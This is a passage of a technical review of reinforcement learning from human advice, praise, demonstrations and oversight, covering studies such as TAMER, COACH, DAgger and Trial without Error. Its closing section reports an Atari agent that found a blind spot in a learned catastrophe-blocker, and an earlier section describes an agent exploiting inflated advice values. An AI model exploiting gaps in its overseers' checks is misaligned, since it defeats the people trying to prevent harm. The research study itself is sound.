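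Suppose another adviser is also right 80% of the time, but misunderstands one fifth of the squares and always mislabels those. In these squares, all five labels agree on the wrong answer, and the formula gives that answer a probability of 99.9%. More labels raise the probability further. Both advisers have the same consistency figure, but a simulation that flips labels at random tests only the first kind. Later studies tested policy shaping with real people.

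### Orders and suggestions

A label comes after the learner's move, so it can't prevent that move. In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) multiply the policy's action probabilities by the adviser's before the learner acts. An adviser who puts all the probability on one action gives an order, and one who spreads it out makes a suggestion. When there is no advice, the adviser's probabilities are equal and have no effect.

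The learner uses policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Ordinary policy gradient assumes that every action was drawn from the learner's own probabilities, so it can break down when someone else takes control. Directed policy gradient multiplies the learner's probabilities by the adviser's inside the network, so it trains the combined policy that chose the action.

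Plisnier and colleagues use a small example to argue that a policy gradient learner can cope with wrong orders. In the first state, one action earns 1 and the other leads to a second state. There the right action earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10, but a mistaken adviser always orders the wrong one. Q-learning values the second state at 10 because its update assumes that the learner will take the best action there. It therefore keeps entering that state and losing 10. Policy gradient learns from the rewards it actually gets, so it comes to choose the action that earns 1.

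Wrong suggestions are easier to overcome, at least for a learner that has already found the right action. Suppose the adviser puts 99% on the wrong one of two actions. A learner that is certain of the right action gives the wrong one a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by the adviser's 99%. If the learner always explores 0.1% of the time, it would take the wrong action about 9% of the time. A learner that starts undecided would try the right action only once in 100 visits, so it might take a long time to become certain.

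The experiments used a floor of 29 by 27 squares divided into five rooms, where each action sends the agent to a particular door or to the goal. With a simulated adviser commenting on 5% of decisions, about 1,000 pieces of advice improved the results from the start. A similar number of rewards and punishments made no clear difference early on. In another test, 700 pieces of advice led to a slightly better policy than 10,000 punishments did. These runs varied the amount of advice but not its error rate, so the evidence that directed policy gradient tolerates errors comes mainly from the small examples.

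### When to spend a limited budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how a trained agent should advise a beginner if it can make only a fixed number of suggestions. They imposed the limit mainly because future human students would have limited patience, but a human adviser's time is limited too.

They compared four ways for the teacher to spend its budget:

- Early advising: advise in every state until the budget runs out.
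- Importance advising: advise only in states where the choice matters enough.
- Mistake correcting: have the student announce its next action, and advise only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- Predictive advising: do the same, but guess the student's next action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state is the difference between the teacher's highest and lowest action values there. For the delivery robot, the square west of the staircase has an importance of 0.66, because the best move is worth 0.66 and falling is worth 0. The square just north of it has an importance of 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the teacher would give advice only in the four squares that border the staircase.

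In a full-sized version of Pac-Man, the teacher could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one good game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. For students that could learn to play well, early advising, which uses up the advice at the start, was not significantly better than no advice. The other three methods all helped, and mistake correcting helped most. It worked best when the teacher spread its advice over about 100 games. Weaker students, which had a simpler policy to learn, also benefited from early advising, and did best when the teacher gave most of its advice in the first ten games.

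Predictive advising performed almost as well as mistake correcting in Pac-Man, where the teacher's guesses about the student's action were usually right 80–90% of the time. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the guesses were right only about half the time and the advantage mostly disappeared.

A teacher can also help a student with more potential than the teacher has. Pac-Man agents with one set of inputs typically reached about 2,600 points, while those with better inputs reached about 3,800. Weaker teachers used mistake correcting and predictive advising to speed up stronger students' learning, and the students later outperformed them. Unlike the learners of Plaut and colleagues, these students see rewards, so they are not limited to imitating the teacher.

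These results are probably the best case for each method. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the most effective. The teacher calculated importance from action values it had already learned, whereas a person would have to judge it by eye. Torrey and Taylor also excluded human error from their study.

### Advice that looks harmless

The learner can also decide when to ask for advice. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025), Golivand, Shindo and colleagues have the learner review its latest attempt after each round of training, find the state where its policy is most uncertain, and ask an expert what to do there. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is highest when the policy gives every action the same probability.

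Before testing these questions, the researchers tried giving one piece of advice at the start. They used a version of the Atari game Kangaroo with the enemies removed, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. The advice was to go up whenever the kangaroo is on a ladder. They expected this to speed up learning, but the kangaroo began climbing down ladders so that it could climb them again.

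The advice was sensible, but the way the algorithm used it caused the problem. After an advised move, the algorithm raises that move's value to at least slightly above that of any alternative. This made climbing appear more valuable than it was, so returning to the bottom of a ladder seemed worthwhile. With potential-based advice, the learner would have lost the added value on the way down.

The measured harm was smaller than this description suggests. Golivand and colleagues scored each policy by how many rules it followed from a list GPT-5 had written. In the version without enemies, learners followed all three rules both with no advice and with the ladder advice. The score fell to two only when the advice was combined with reward shaping. A difference of one rule is weak evidence, but the example shows how a correct instruction can produce a bad policy.

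Asking for advice during training worked better. In a version of Kangaroo with a hostile monkey, learners followed one of four rules without advice, three when they could ask three questions, and all four when the expert also identified which features of the situation were the reason for the advice. From these reasons, the learner can work out when the advice applies, which it can't do from a bare instruction such as "north". In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the expert said to go up because oxygen was low, so the learner applied the advice wherever oxygen was low. Adding reasons raised the average score from 40 to 110 after 300,000 steps.

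Entropy is only a rough guide to when advice is needed. A delivery robot that cannot choose between north and south next to the staircase has high entropy but needs no advice, because both moves are equally good. A robot that is wrongly certain it should go east has zero entropy, so it would never ask for advice.

### Degraded experts compared on the same tasks

Engineers often have a working controller that is useful but not optimal, and researchers have proposed several ways to learn from one. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, May 2026) compares five of these methods, all using the same underlying algorithm (SAC). The tasks were flying an aircraft in a circle, controlling the levels in four water tanks, running a glass furnace and making a simulated cheetah run. The table shows the average return after a million steps on three of the tasks.

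| Method | How it uses the expert | Aircraft | Water tanks | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | Not at all | −6,099 | 243.1 | 666.9 |
| IBRL | Takes the expert's action or the learner's, whichever has the higher estimated value | 9,536 | 239.4 | 813.5 |
| JSRL (curriculum) | The expert starts each attempt and hands over earlier as training continues | 9,291 | 239.0 | 817.5 |
| JSRL (training-time) | The expert acts alone for the first part of training and then leaves | 9,651 | 237.2 | 773.5 |
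| Residual SAC | The learner adds a limited correction to the expert's action | 3,211 | 250.4 | 738.8 |
| EDGE | Picks between the two actions at random, favouring the one with the higher cautious estimate | 9,409 | 242.7 | 751.2 |

No method was best on every task. All of them gained a great deal on the aircraft task, even though the expert there was weak. Where the expert was strong, as in the tank and furnace tasks, none gained more than about 3% over learning alone.

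Berthelot and colleagues identify three ways the methods fail. The first affects IBRL when the expert is nearly as good as a trained learner. IBRL always takes the expert's action where that action looks better, so it gets no new evidence about what the learner's action would have done there. On the water tanks, IBRL ended up slightly worse than learning alone. This effect is the least certain of the three because it is small and did not appear on the furnace.

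Residual SAC does badly when the expert is poor, because the learner can change the expert's action only by a limited amount, which is not enough to fix serious faults. This is why it did so much worse than the other methods on the aircraft task. The same limit helps when the expert is good, because the learner matches the expert from the first step.

The third problem affects the version of JSRL that stops using the expert after the first part of training. If the expert was badly tuned, the learner starts from poor data and gets no more help. With one level of mistuning on the aircraft task, this version's return fell from 9,651 to −6,590, which is worse than learning without the expert. EDGE, which can use the expert throughout training, did significantly better, but its return fell to −4,745, and it lost over 90% of its advantage over learning without the expert. On the cheetah task, only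 that version of JSRL had such a large drop.

A badly tuned controller makes similar mistakes every time it is in the same situation, like the adviser who always mislabels the same squares, so collecting more of its actions doesn't average the errors away. Other kinds of error changed the ranking of the methods. When the researchers added a constant error to the expert's actions, or noise to the agent's observations, only after training, Residual SAC was the only method that still had a positive return on the aircraft task.

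Berthelot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method according to how good the expert is, whether a failure ends the attempt, and what kind of error is likely. They worked out this rule after seeing the results on the same four tasks, so it still needs testing on others. They found no method that does best when the expert is badly tuned in training and errors also occur after deployment.

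### Learning from a planner that never reached the goal

An expert can be useful even if it always fails. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Affinita, Xu and colleagues let a learner and an expert take turns during each attempt. They divide the attempt into blocks of, for example, 100 steps. The expert controls each block with probability λ, and otherwise the learner does. The learner imitates the expert in the expert's blocks and learns from reward in its own.

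The algorithm adjusts λ by comparing the two kinds of block. It moves λ in the direction of

Σ Γʲ E[A_expert − A_learner] − cσ,

where j numbers the blocks, Γ is the discount over one block, and each A is how much better than average a block is when the expert or the learner controls it. The last term is a price for using the expert, set at c times the typical variation between blocks, σ. The expert's share therefore grows only while the expert is clearly ahead. Without the price, a learner that had caught up with the expert would have no reason to stop using it. On 13 of 25 simulated control tasks, the expert's share then never reached zero.

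The method was tested on a slippery version of the game Frozen Lake. The agent has to cross a grid of 36 by 36 cells, about a third of which are holes that end the attempt. It earns a reward only at the goal, 123 cells away by the shortest route. On each step, there is a 30% chance that the agent slips sideways instead of moving in the direction it chose. The expert never reached the goal. It is a planner that ignores slipping and follows the shortest route, which passes very close to the holes.

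| Method | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Learned expert share | 98.5% |
| JSRL | 27.6% |
| Kickstarting (copies the expert less and less over time) | 3.7% |
| Copying the expert first, then reinforcement learning | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (PPO) | 0% |

PPO alone never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The planner alone produced a route that was only roughly right. Combining them worked where each had failed, because the learner kept the planner's route but learned to avoid the holes.

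This test used one map and five training runs per method, and a variant of JSRL had done well in Berthelot and colleagues' comparison, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The method had a smaller advantage across the 25 control tasks, where it typically needed about 40% as many steps as PPO to reach a good score. It also relied less on worse experts. On one balancing task, the expert planned with a model of the equipment. The learner stopped using the expert after 9.8 million steps when the model was exact, and after 2.2 million when the masses in the model were 90% too low.

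The Frozen Lake result depends on the learner being able to fail and try again. Each method had 20 million steps of practice, and falling into a hole only meant starting over. A learner with a single attempt could not use this planner safely. Kosoy's algorithm treats any action the adviser might take as safe, so it would follow the planner along the edges of the holes until it slipped into one.

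## Studies of people teaching a learner

Researchers have studied how people teach by asking them to train a simulated cook, a virtual dog, several game characters and, in one case, a real robot. These teachers often used praise and blame in ways the algorithms did not allow for. They did better when they could tell the learner what to do next, but they left out much of what it needed to know.

### Praise as a fixed score

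TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, learns from a person's approval. The person watches the learner and sends positive or negative signals, which are added together if they come in quick succession. TAMER treats each total as a sample of how much the person approves of an action in a given state, and learns to predict that approval. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, ignoring any approval it might receive later. A delivery robot trained this way has no reason to step back so that it can be praised for stepping forward again, because stepping back brings no praise itself.

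TAMER still assumes that each action in each state has one correct score, as does ordinary Q-learning with human signals as the reward. Three findings about human teachers conflict with this assumption.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated cook, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Participants used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, either about the situation in general or, by clicking on an object, about that object. They could not give instructions. The researchers told them that both kinds of reward were feedback, and paid them $5 to $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone after the teaching. All but one of the participants succeeded.

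Many people used the rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. The clearest evidence comes from moments when Sophie was facing the shelf with an empty bowl or tray on it. No correct sequence involved leaving these objects there, so praise for them could only mean "use this". Fifteen of the 18 people gave such praise. Eight people gave less than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last.

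Q-learning credits every reward to the most recent action. If Sophie has just made a mistake and the teacher praises the bowl as a hint, the algorithm raises the value of the mistake and learns nothing about the bowl.

People also gave more praise than blame. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. People may also have concluded that punishment had no effect, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it. Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action. If every reward had been +1 or −1, Sophie would have received about 0.3 per action on average just for continuing to act, which would have given her an incentive never to finish the cake.

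The amount of feedback also changed during training. Thomaz and colleagues expected it to fall as people got used to the task, but it rose over the first three quarters, apparently because people noticed that their rewards were working. Other researchers have seen trainers give less feedback as the learner improves. Either way, the same action gets different amounts of feedback at different times. A software error cut short four of the 18 sessions in the Thomaz study, so some of its results are based on 13 people.

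### The same step praised and punished

The third finding is that people's feedback depends on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog ignored this feedback and followed a script. Its first two walks differed between groups of participants, and on the third it always took a safe but slow detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of the third walk.

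| The dog's first two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the forbidden squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

A fixed reward function cannot give the same step in the same place both a positive and a negative score. But the results only partly support the view that people rate an action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour. If a dog always takes the detour, that step has zero advantage, yet people punished it. They seem to have compared the dog's route with the best one as well as with its past routes.

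COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, changes the policy directly. After a signal f about action a in state s, it adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability of taking that action and α is the learning rate. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the signals match the advantage on average, the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum. People cannot see the learner's policy, so they have to estimate it from the learner's behaviour.

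One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The signals were −1, +1 and +4. Each one also affected earlier actions, by an amount that shrank with every step back. For −1 and +1, the effect was multiplied by 0.95 at each step, so it halved in about half a second. For +4, the multiplier was 0.9999, so halving took nearly four minutes and a single press could reward most of a training session. The trainer used this for a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow a pink ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then pressed +4. The robot afterwards went to the cylinder without the ball.

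TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the researchers used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still whenever the ball was in view, and they also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the researchers rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

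Suppose the rapid rewards had led TAMER to estimate a score of 10 for staying and 6 for driving. A single reward of 1 would then be evidence that 10 was too high. If the estimate for staying moved halfway to 1, it would fall to 5.5, and driving would have the higher score. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but the reward would have lowered the estimate for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues present the robot trials as a qualitative demonstration. The trainer knew the algorithm well, so the trials do not show how quickly other people could teach the robot.

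### Judging the last action or choosing the next one

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of input directly. They asked 20 students with no experience of machine learning to help with Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task that Torrey and Taylor had used. Ten students pressed a key to agree or disagree with the car's last action, and the other ten pressed a key to send it left or right next. All of them first heard an explanation of the best strategy. They had half a second per step to respond and could stop whenever they thought the car had learned or they were tired of helping.

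The students who chose the next action gave advice on more than twice as many steps as the students who judged the last action, and their advice was almost twice as accurate. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the students who judged the last action must have been right only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The formula that Griffith and colleagues use for labels would give these students' labels almost no weight.

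The students probably understood the task better than this suggests. Bignold and colleagues think delay was the main cause. In Mountain Car, the best action usually stays the same for many steps, so "left" is usually still right one step later. An untrained car changes its action almost at random, so a late "good" often gets applied to an action the student didn't mean. An algorithm that corrects for delay, as COACH does, might have recovered much of the information in the students' feedback. Advice on the next action was least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. Late advice would also be less accurate near a staircase, where one step can change which move is safe.

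Bignold and colleagues conclude that people who choose the next action are also willing to help for longer. Their evidence is the number of steps on which people gave advice, not the number of minutes they spent. Most people in both groups said they were happy with the time they had spent. The researchers also counted results as significant up to a p-value of 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their results. At the usual limit of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps are still significant, but the difference in the share of steps with advice (p = 0.11) is not.

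### What silence means

People judge actions much better when they have time. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to label moves in recorded games of Pac-Man as "correct" or "bad". Pac-Man paused after each move. A learner then played 1,000 games using the labels, treating each label as 70% likely to be right. A programmed teacher labelled the same moves, approving those that matched its own winning policy. The table shows the learner's average score over the 1,000 games on two boards.

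| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 426 | 354 |
| Programmed teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People who heard that silence would count as "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People who heard that silence would count as "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the programmed teacher to do better than people. But it knew only one way to win and marked good alternatives as bad, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. This version of policy shaping suits teachers who accept several ways because it scores each action separately, so praise for one route doesn't count against another. The programmed teacher was a fairly weak comparison, though, and one that recognised every winning move might have done better than the volunteers.

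People gave no label for 30% of the moves on average. The learner scored higher when it counted silence as "good" than when it counted silence as "bad" or ignored it. This was true even when the people teaching it had heard that silence would count as "bad".

This may mean that people tend to stay silent when they are satisfied. Cederborg and colleagues offer another explanation. The moves in the recordings were better than random ones, so labelling every move "good" helped the learner more than labelling every move "bad". Silence might mean something else if the learner were playing badly. They suggest working out what silence means for each teacher separately.

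### Frustration

People may stop teaching a learner that annoys them, so Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, measured frustration as well as score. Their algorithm treats a spoken instruction as a push. After hearing "right", the agent keeps going right for a set number of steps, then returns to choosing its own actions by reinforcement learning. It remembers the instruction for every state it passed through and follows it there in future, unless the person says something different. Krening and Feigh suggest making each instruction last between two and eight seconds, which is about 60 to 240 decisions for a robot that makes one every 33 milliseconds.

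Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent used Newtonian Action Advice and responded to four words, "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other used policy shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism in any wording, which a program classified as positive or negative. Afterwards, participants rated each agent from 0 to 10 on several scales.

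Participants found the agent that took instructions less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer about how it used their input. It also earned more reward after less training time, although people gave both agents about the same number of inputs. The agents differed in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving instructions from the effect of having them followed immediately. When people explained their frustration, they mentioned feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, complicated ways of giving input, and delays before the agent acted on it, but not the agent's score or how long training took.

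These complaints create a problem for the many algorithms that protect the learner from bad advice by limiting its influence or phasing it out. Krening and Feigh had found in earlier work that people get more frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time, because it seems to be ignoring them. Their agent therefore always obeys, even if the instruction is dangerous or it could earn more reward by doing something else. With a simulated adviser, four instructions were enough to guide it around the radiation in 12 steps, two more than the shortest route.

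Tests with simulated advisers can also give misleading results about the algorithm. When a program gave advice 20% of the time, agents that followed each instruction for five steps learned worse policies than those that followed it for one. The five-step agents kept walking into walls until the program happened to give new advice, whereas a person would have seen this and corrected it at once.

### "Jump on enemies"

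People giving spoken advice rarely say when it applies. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, asked five people to explain how to play a Mario game. The participants gave advice such as "jump on enemies", but none of them specified a distance, relative position or speed. A learner needs to know how close to an enemy it should be when it jumps.

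These explanations were not what Najar and Chetouani call general advice, because they lacked some of the information needed to put them into practice. They also left out whole situations. Falling into chasms was the most common way to die, yet nobody gave usable advice about chasms when explaining the game freely. Three of the five people did when the researchers asked for one action for each object they could remember, and all five did when they had a list of objects with pictures. Similarly, DEC's experts had recalled many of R1's missing rules only when they saw a mistake.

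When people had to fit their advice to the pattern "when Mario encounters an object, he should do this action", the number of usable sentences rose from 19 to 27, but almost all of them said to jump. A player who only jumps straight up eventually loses. Krening and colleagues think people were concentrating too hard on the format. The answers became more varied again when people could choose from lists.

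*Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposed a way to fill in the missing conditions. The learner keeps a separate table of action values for each type of object. Each row stands for one situation, such as an enemy two squares to the right. The learner follows the advice the first several times it meets each situation, such as the first 25, and records the rewards. After that it relies on the values it has learned, so it keeps following the advice only where the advice worked. A learner with the advice to jump right at enemies found that this worked when the enemy was to Mario's right, neither too near nor too far, but failed when the enemy was directly overhead.

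People also give warnings, such as "do not walk into enemies". The learner temporarily assigns +2,000 to each advised action and −2,000 to each action it was warned against, then adds up the values for all the objects in view. The table shows an example from the 2017 paper with one coin and one enemy.

| Action | Coin | Enemy | Total at first | Total after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 | +2,000 | +2,000 | 60 |
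| Walk right | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 | −40 |
| Walk left | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 | −1 |

At first, the learner gives missing a coin the same weight as running into an enemy. With experience, it learns to weigh them differently and comes to rate walking left above walking right. In one comparison, adding warnings to advice roughly doubled the reward.

After 400 rounds of training, the learner with the best participant's advice fell into chasms 16% of the time, compared with 34% for a learner with no advice. That participant was the best of five, so typical advice would probably help less. A learner given deliberately bad advice also ended up at 34%, so the advice did no lasting harm. Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from, because it earned some reward and so made the learner less likely to try something better.

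The learner can only discover conditions that its description of the situation includes. Here the description left out Mario's speed, so the learner could not tell a fast approach to a chasm from a slow one. The learner also discovers these conditions by failing. Following "jump right" 25 times in every situation is harmless in a game that restarts, but a real robot following "go east" would fall down the staircase the first time the advice was wrong.

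### Half an hour of coaching

The learner can instead practise following instructions before a human teaches it. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022), a program first gives the learner instructions on simple tasks and rewards it for following them. A coach then guides it through a new task, for example by clicking on the next point it should head for. Finally, the learner trains a second policy to copy the successful attempts without instructions. The coach doesn't need to know how to control the robot, because they only supply the route and the learner handles the movements.

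Researchers at Berkeley coached learners for 30 minutes on each of two tasks. In the first, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. Nobody could demonstrate this by hand, so they compared coaching with reinforcement learning from a scripted reward that scored every step. The coached learner did about as well as one that had received about 3,000 more signals, counting each reward and each piece of advice as one signal. In the second task, on a grid of rooms and objects, they compared coaching with 30 minutes of human demonstrations using arrow keys. Coaching had a slightly lower average success rate, and its results varied more between runs.

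Each condition had only two or three runs, and Watkins and colleagues call the results suggestive. The 30 minutes also exclude the earlier training with the scripted coach. They did count that training in tests on a simpler maze, where programs played every part, and their method needed about an eighth as many signals as demonstrations. The earlier training was worthwhile only after the learner had used it on four new mazes. In some larger mazes, the method stopped improving, while ordinary reinforcement learning eventually succeeded almost every time.

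### Real advisers and assumed ones

Most difficulties with human feedback arise when people judge what the learner has done, but the theorems about delegation require a person to choose an action. The dog study shows that a person's praise depends on the learner's habits, but someone choosing between north and east can ignore those habits. The results on evaluative feedback are therefore a problem for algorithms that treat praise as a fixed reward, and much less of a problem for the theorems of Kosoy or of Plaut and colleagues.

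These studies barely test the theorems' other requirements. Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same situation. Cederborg and colleagues showed people the same moves twice, mirroring the second recording so that it looked new. But they changed the instructions in between, so any difference in people's answers could have come from the instructions.

Algorithms such as Advise assume that a person's errors are independent, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again. The late key presses in Mountain Car were not independent either, since they clustered where the best action changed.

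Kosoy's proof depends on the adviser avoiding irreversible mistakes, but the studies provide almost no evidence about whether people do. In the games, a disaster only meant starting again, and nobody measured how often an adviser recommended one. Showing with 95% confidence that a person makes fatal mistakes less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 decisions without a fatal mistake. At two decisions a second, that is more than four hours of continuous advice. The people in these studies, many of them students or researchers, taught for much shorter periods, and tiredness could raise the error rate in a longer session.

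## Demonstrations and takeovers: error analysis and robot trials

People can also teach by doing the task themselves, from start to finish in a demonstration or for a few seconds in a takeover. Either way, the learner gets a record of situations and the actions the person took in them. The simplest way to use this record is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the person's action in each situation. It needs no reward function or trial and error.

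### Why small errors compound

A cloned policy that predicts the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly can still fail. Each mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations don't cover, so mistakes compound, as they do in a hand-written policy.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy differs from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over T steps, the cloned policy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

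If ε is 0.01 and T is 100, this comes to 100, the highest possible cost, so the bound is uninformative. A milder example shows where the square comes from. A robot crossing a narrow walkway has a 1% chance of stepping off at each step and never gets back on. If each step off the walkway adds 1 to the cost, the expected cost over 100 steps is about 37. If the robot could always return after one step, it would be about 1. On a longer walkway, the robot has more chances to step off and more steps left afterwards that add to the cost. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected cost from 4.9 to 18.8, almost four times as much.

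DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, collects examples from the places where the learner actually ends up:

1. The learner trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. It runs this policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The learner adds the answers to its data, retrains on everything, and returns to step 2.

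After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a walkway where the expert can step back on at once, u is 1, and the extra cost with the same ε and T is about 1. If getting back takes five steps, the extra cost is about 5. If the wrong action leads down a staircase, u can be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears, which is why irreversible errors need the separate theory of asking for help described earlier. The two bounds also measure ε on different states. DAgger's policy has to be accurate in the states that its own mistakes lead to, which may be harder than being accurate on the expert's route.

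Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a person supplying the steering. The learner used a linear rule to turn a tiny image of the track into a steering angle. Cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 labels each, and never after 15. In a Mario game, where a planning program served as the expert, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance and so never demonstrated what to do right next to one.

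### When plain cloning is enough

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how many demonstrations the learner needs, and find that plain cloning can often avoid the quadratic growth. Their learner minimises the log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's actions.

A simplified version of the argument applies when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the learner has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. It sees 1,000 demonstrations of a 100-step route and keeps a candidate that matches every action in all of them. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator on more than 1% of attempts has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching them all, or about 0.004%, so the chance that any such candidate does is at most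 about 4%. If none does, the learner departs from the demonstrator on no more than 1% of attempts. Even if every step of those attempts is a mistake, the learner makes on average at most one more mistake per attempt than the demonstrator. For a 200-step route the limit is two, so the limit grows in proportion to the length of the route.

This result depends on three conditions. The demonstrator's policy must be among the candidates. The learner must use the same policy at every step, because quadratic growth returns if it learns a separate rule for each step. The demonstrator must also be deterministic. If the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same state, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although Foster and colleagues prove a linear bound for cases where mistakes are recoverable. They also show that, under the three conditions, labelling the states the learner visits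 cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between the clone and the demonstrator. But the demonstrators were trained agents. People fit the conditions less well because they may not take the same route every time. The kart's linear rule almost certainly could not reproduce a person's steering exactly, which may be why extra laps didn't help. Foster and colleagues expect interactive methods to have practical benefits that the current theory does not cover.

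### Labelling without control

DAgger requires a person to label the right action without having full control. In the simplest version, a person labelling the states of a moving car turns a steering wheel that has no effect. Another version switches control between the person and the learner at random from step to step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both versions lower the quality of the labels. People steer by feeling how the car responds, and when it responds late or not at all, they tend to overcorrect, as pilots do when an aircraft's controls seem sluggish.

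People may be inconsistent even with good controls. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act partly from memory, so they may label the same state differently at different times. DAgger's analysis, like the theorems of Plaut and colleagues, assumes an expert with one fixed policy.

Kelly and colleagues addressed this by letting the person decide when to take over. The learner drives until the person thinks it is in danger. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and gives control back. The learner trains only on what the person did while in control. This method works only if the person can spot danger and react in time.

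Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All three methods began with 10,000 recorded actions and added as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In about a kilometre of test driving, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and the takeover method had no collisions and never left the road. They caution that this is too little driving for firm conclusions. In simulation, DAgger also became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time, and they suspect worse labels were the cause.

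### A person who blocks disasters

A person can also block a dangerous action before it happens, as the programmed overseer of Abel and colleagues did on the lava grid. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with real people on three Atari games. They counted one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

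Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the agent. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that were penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent periodically forgot the penalty for entering the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn this.

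In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where points are easier to get, so the agent had a reason to die. After 16 million frames, it discovered that an earlier version of the blocker did not detect the danger when the agent waited in the top right corner for the Coyote to catch it. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames that the overseer had labelled and spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes. The retrained blocker let through only a twentieth as many deaths. The agent's search for reward may have led it to exploit the labelling errors.

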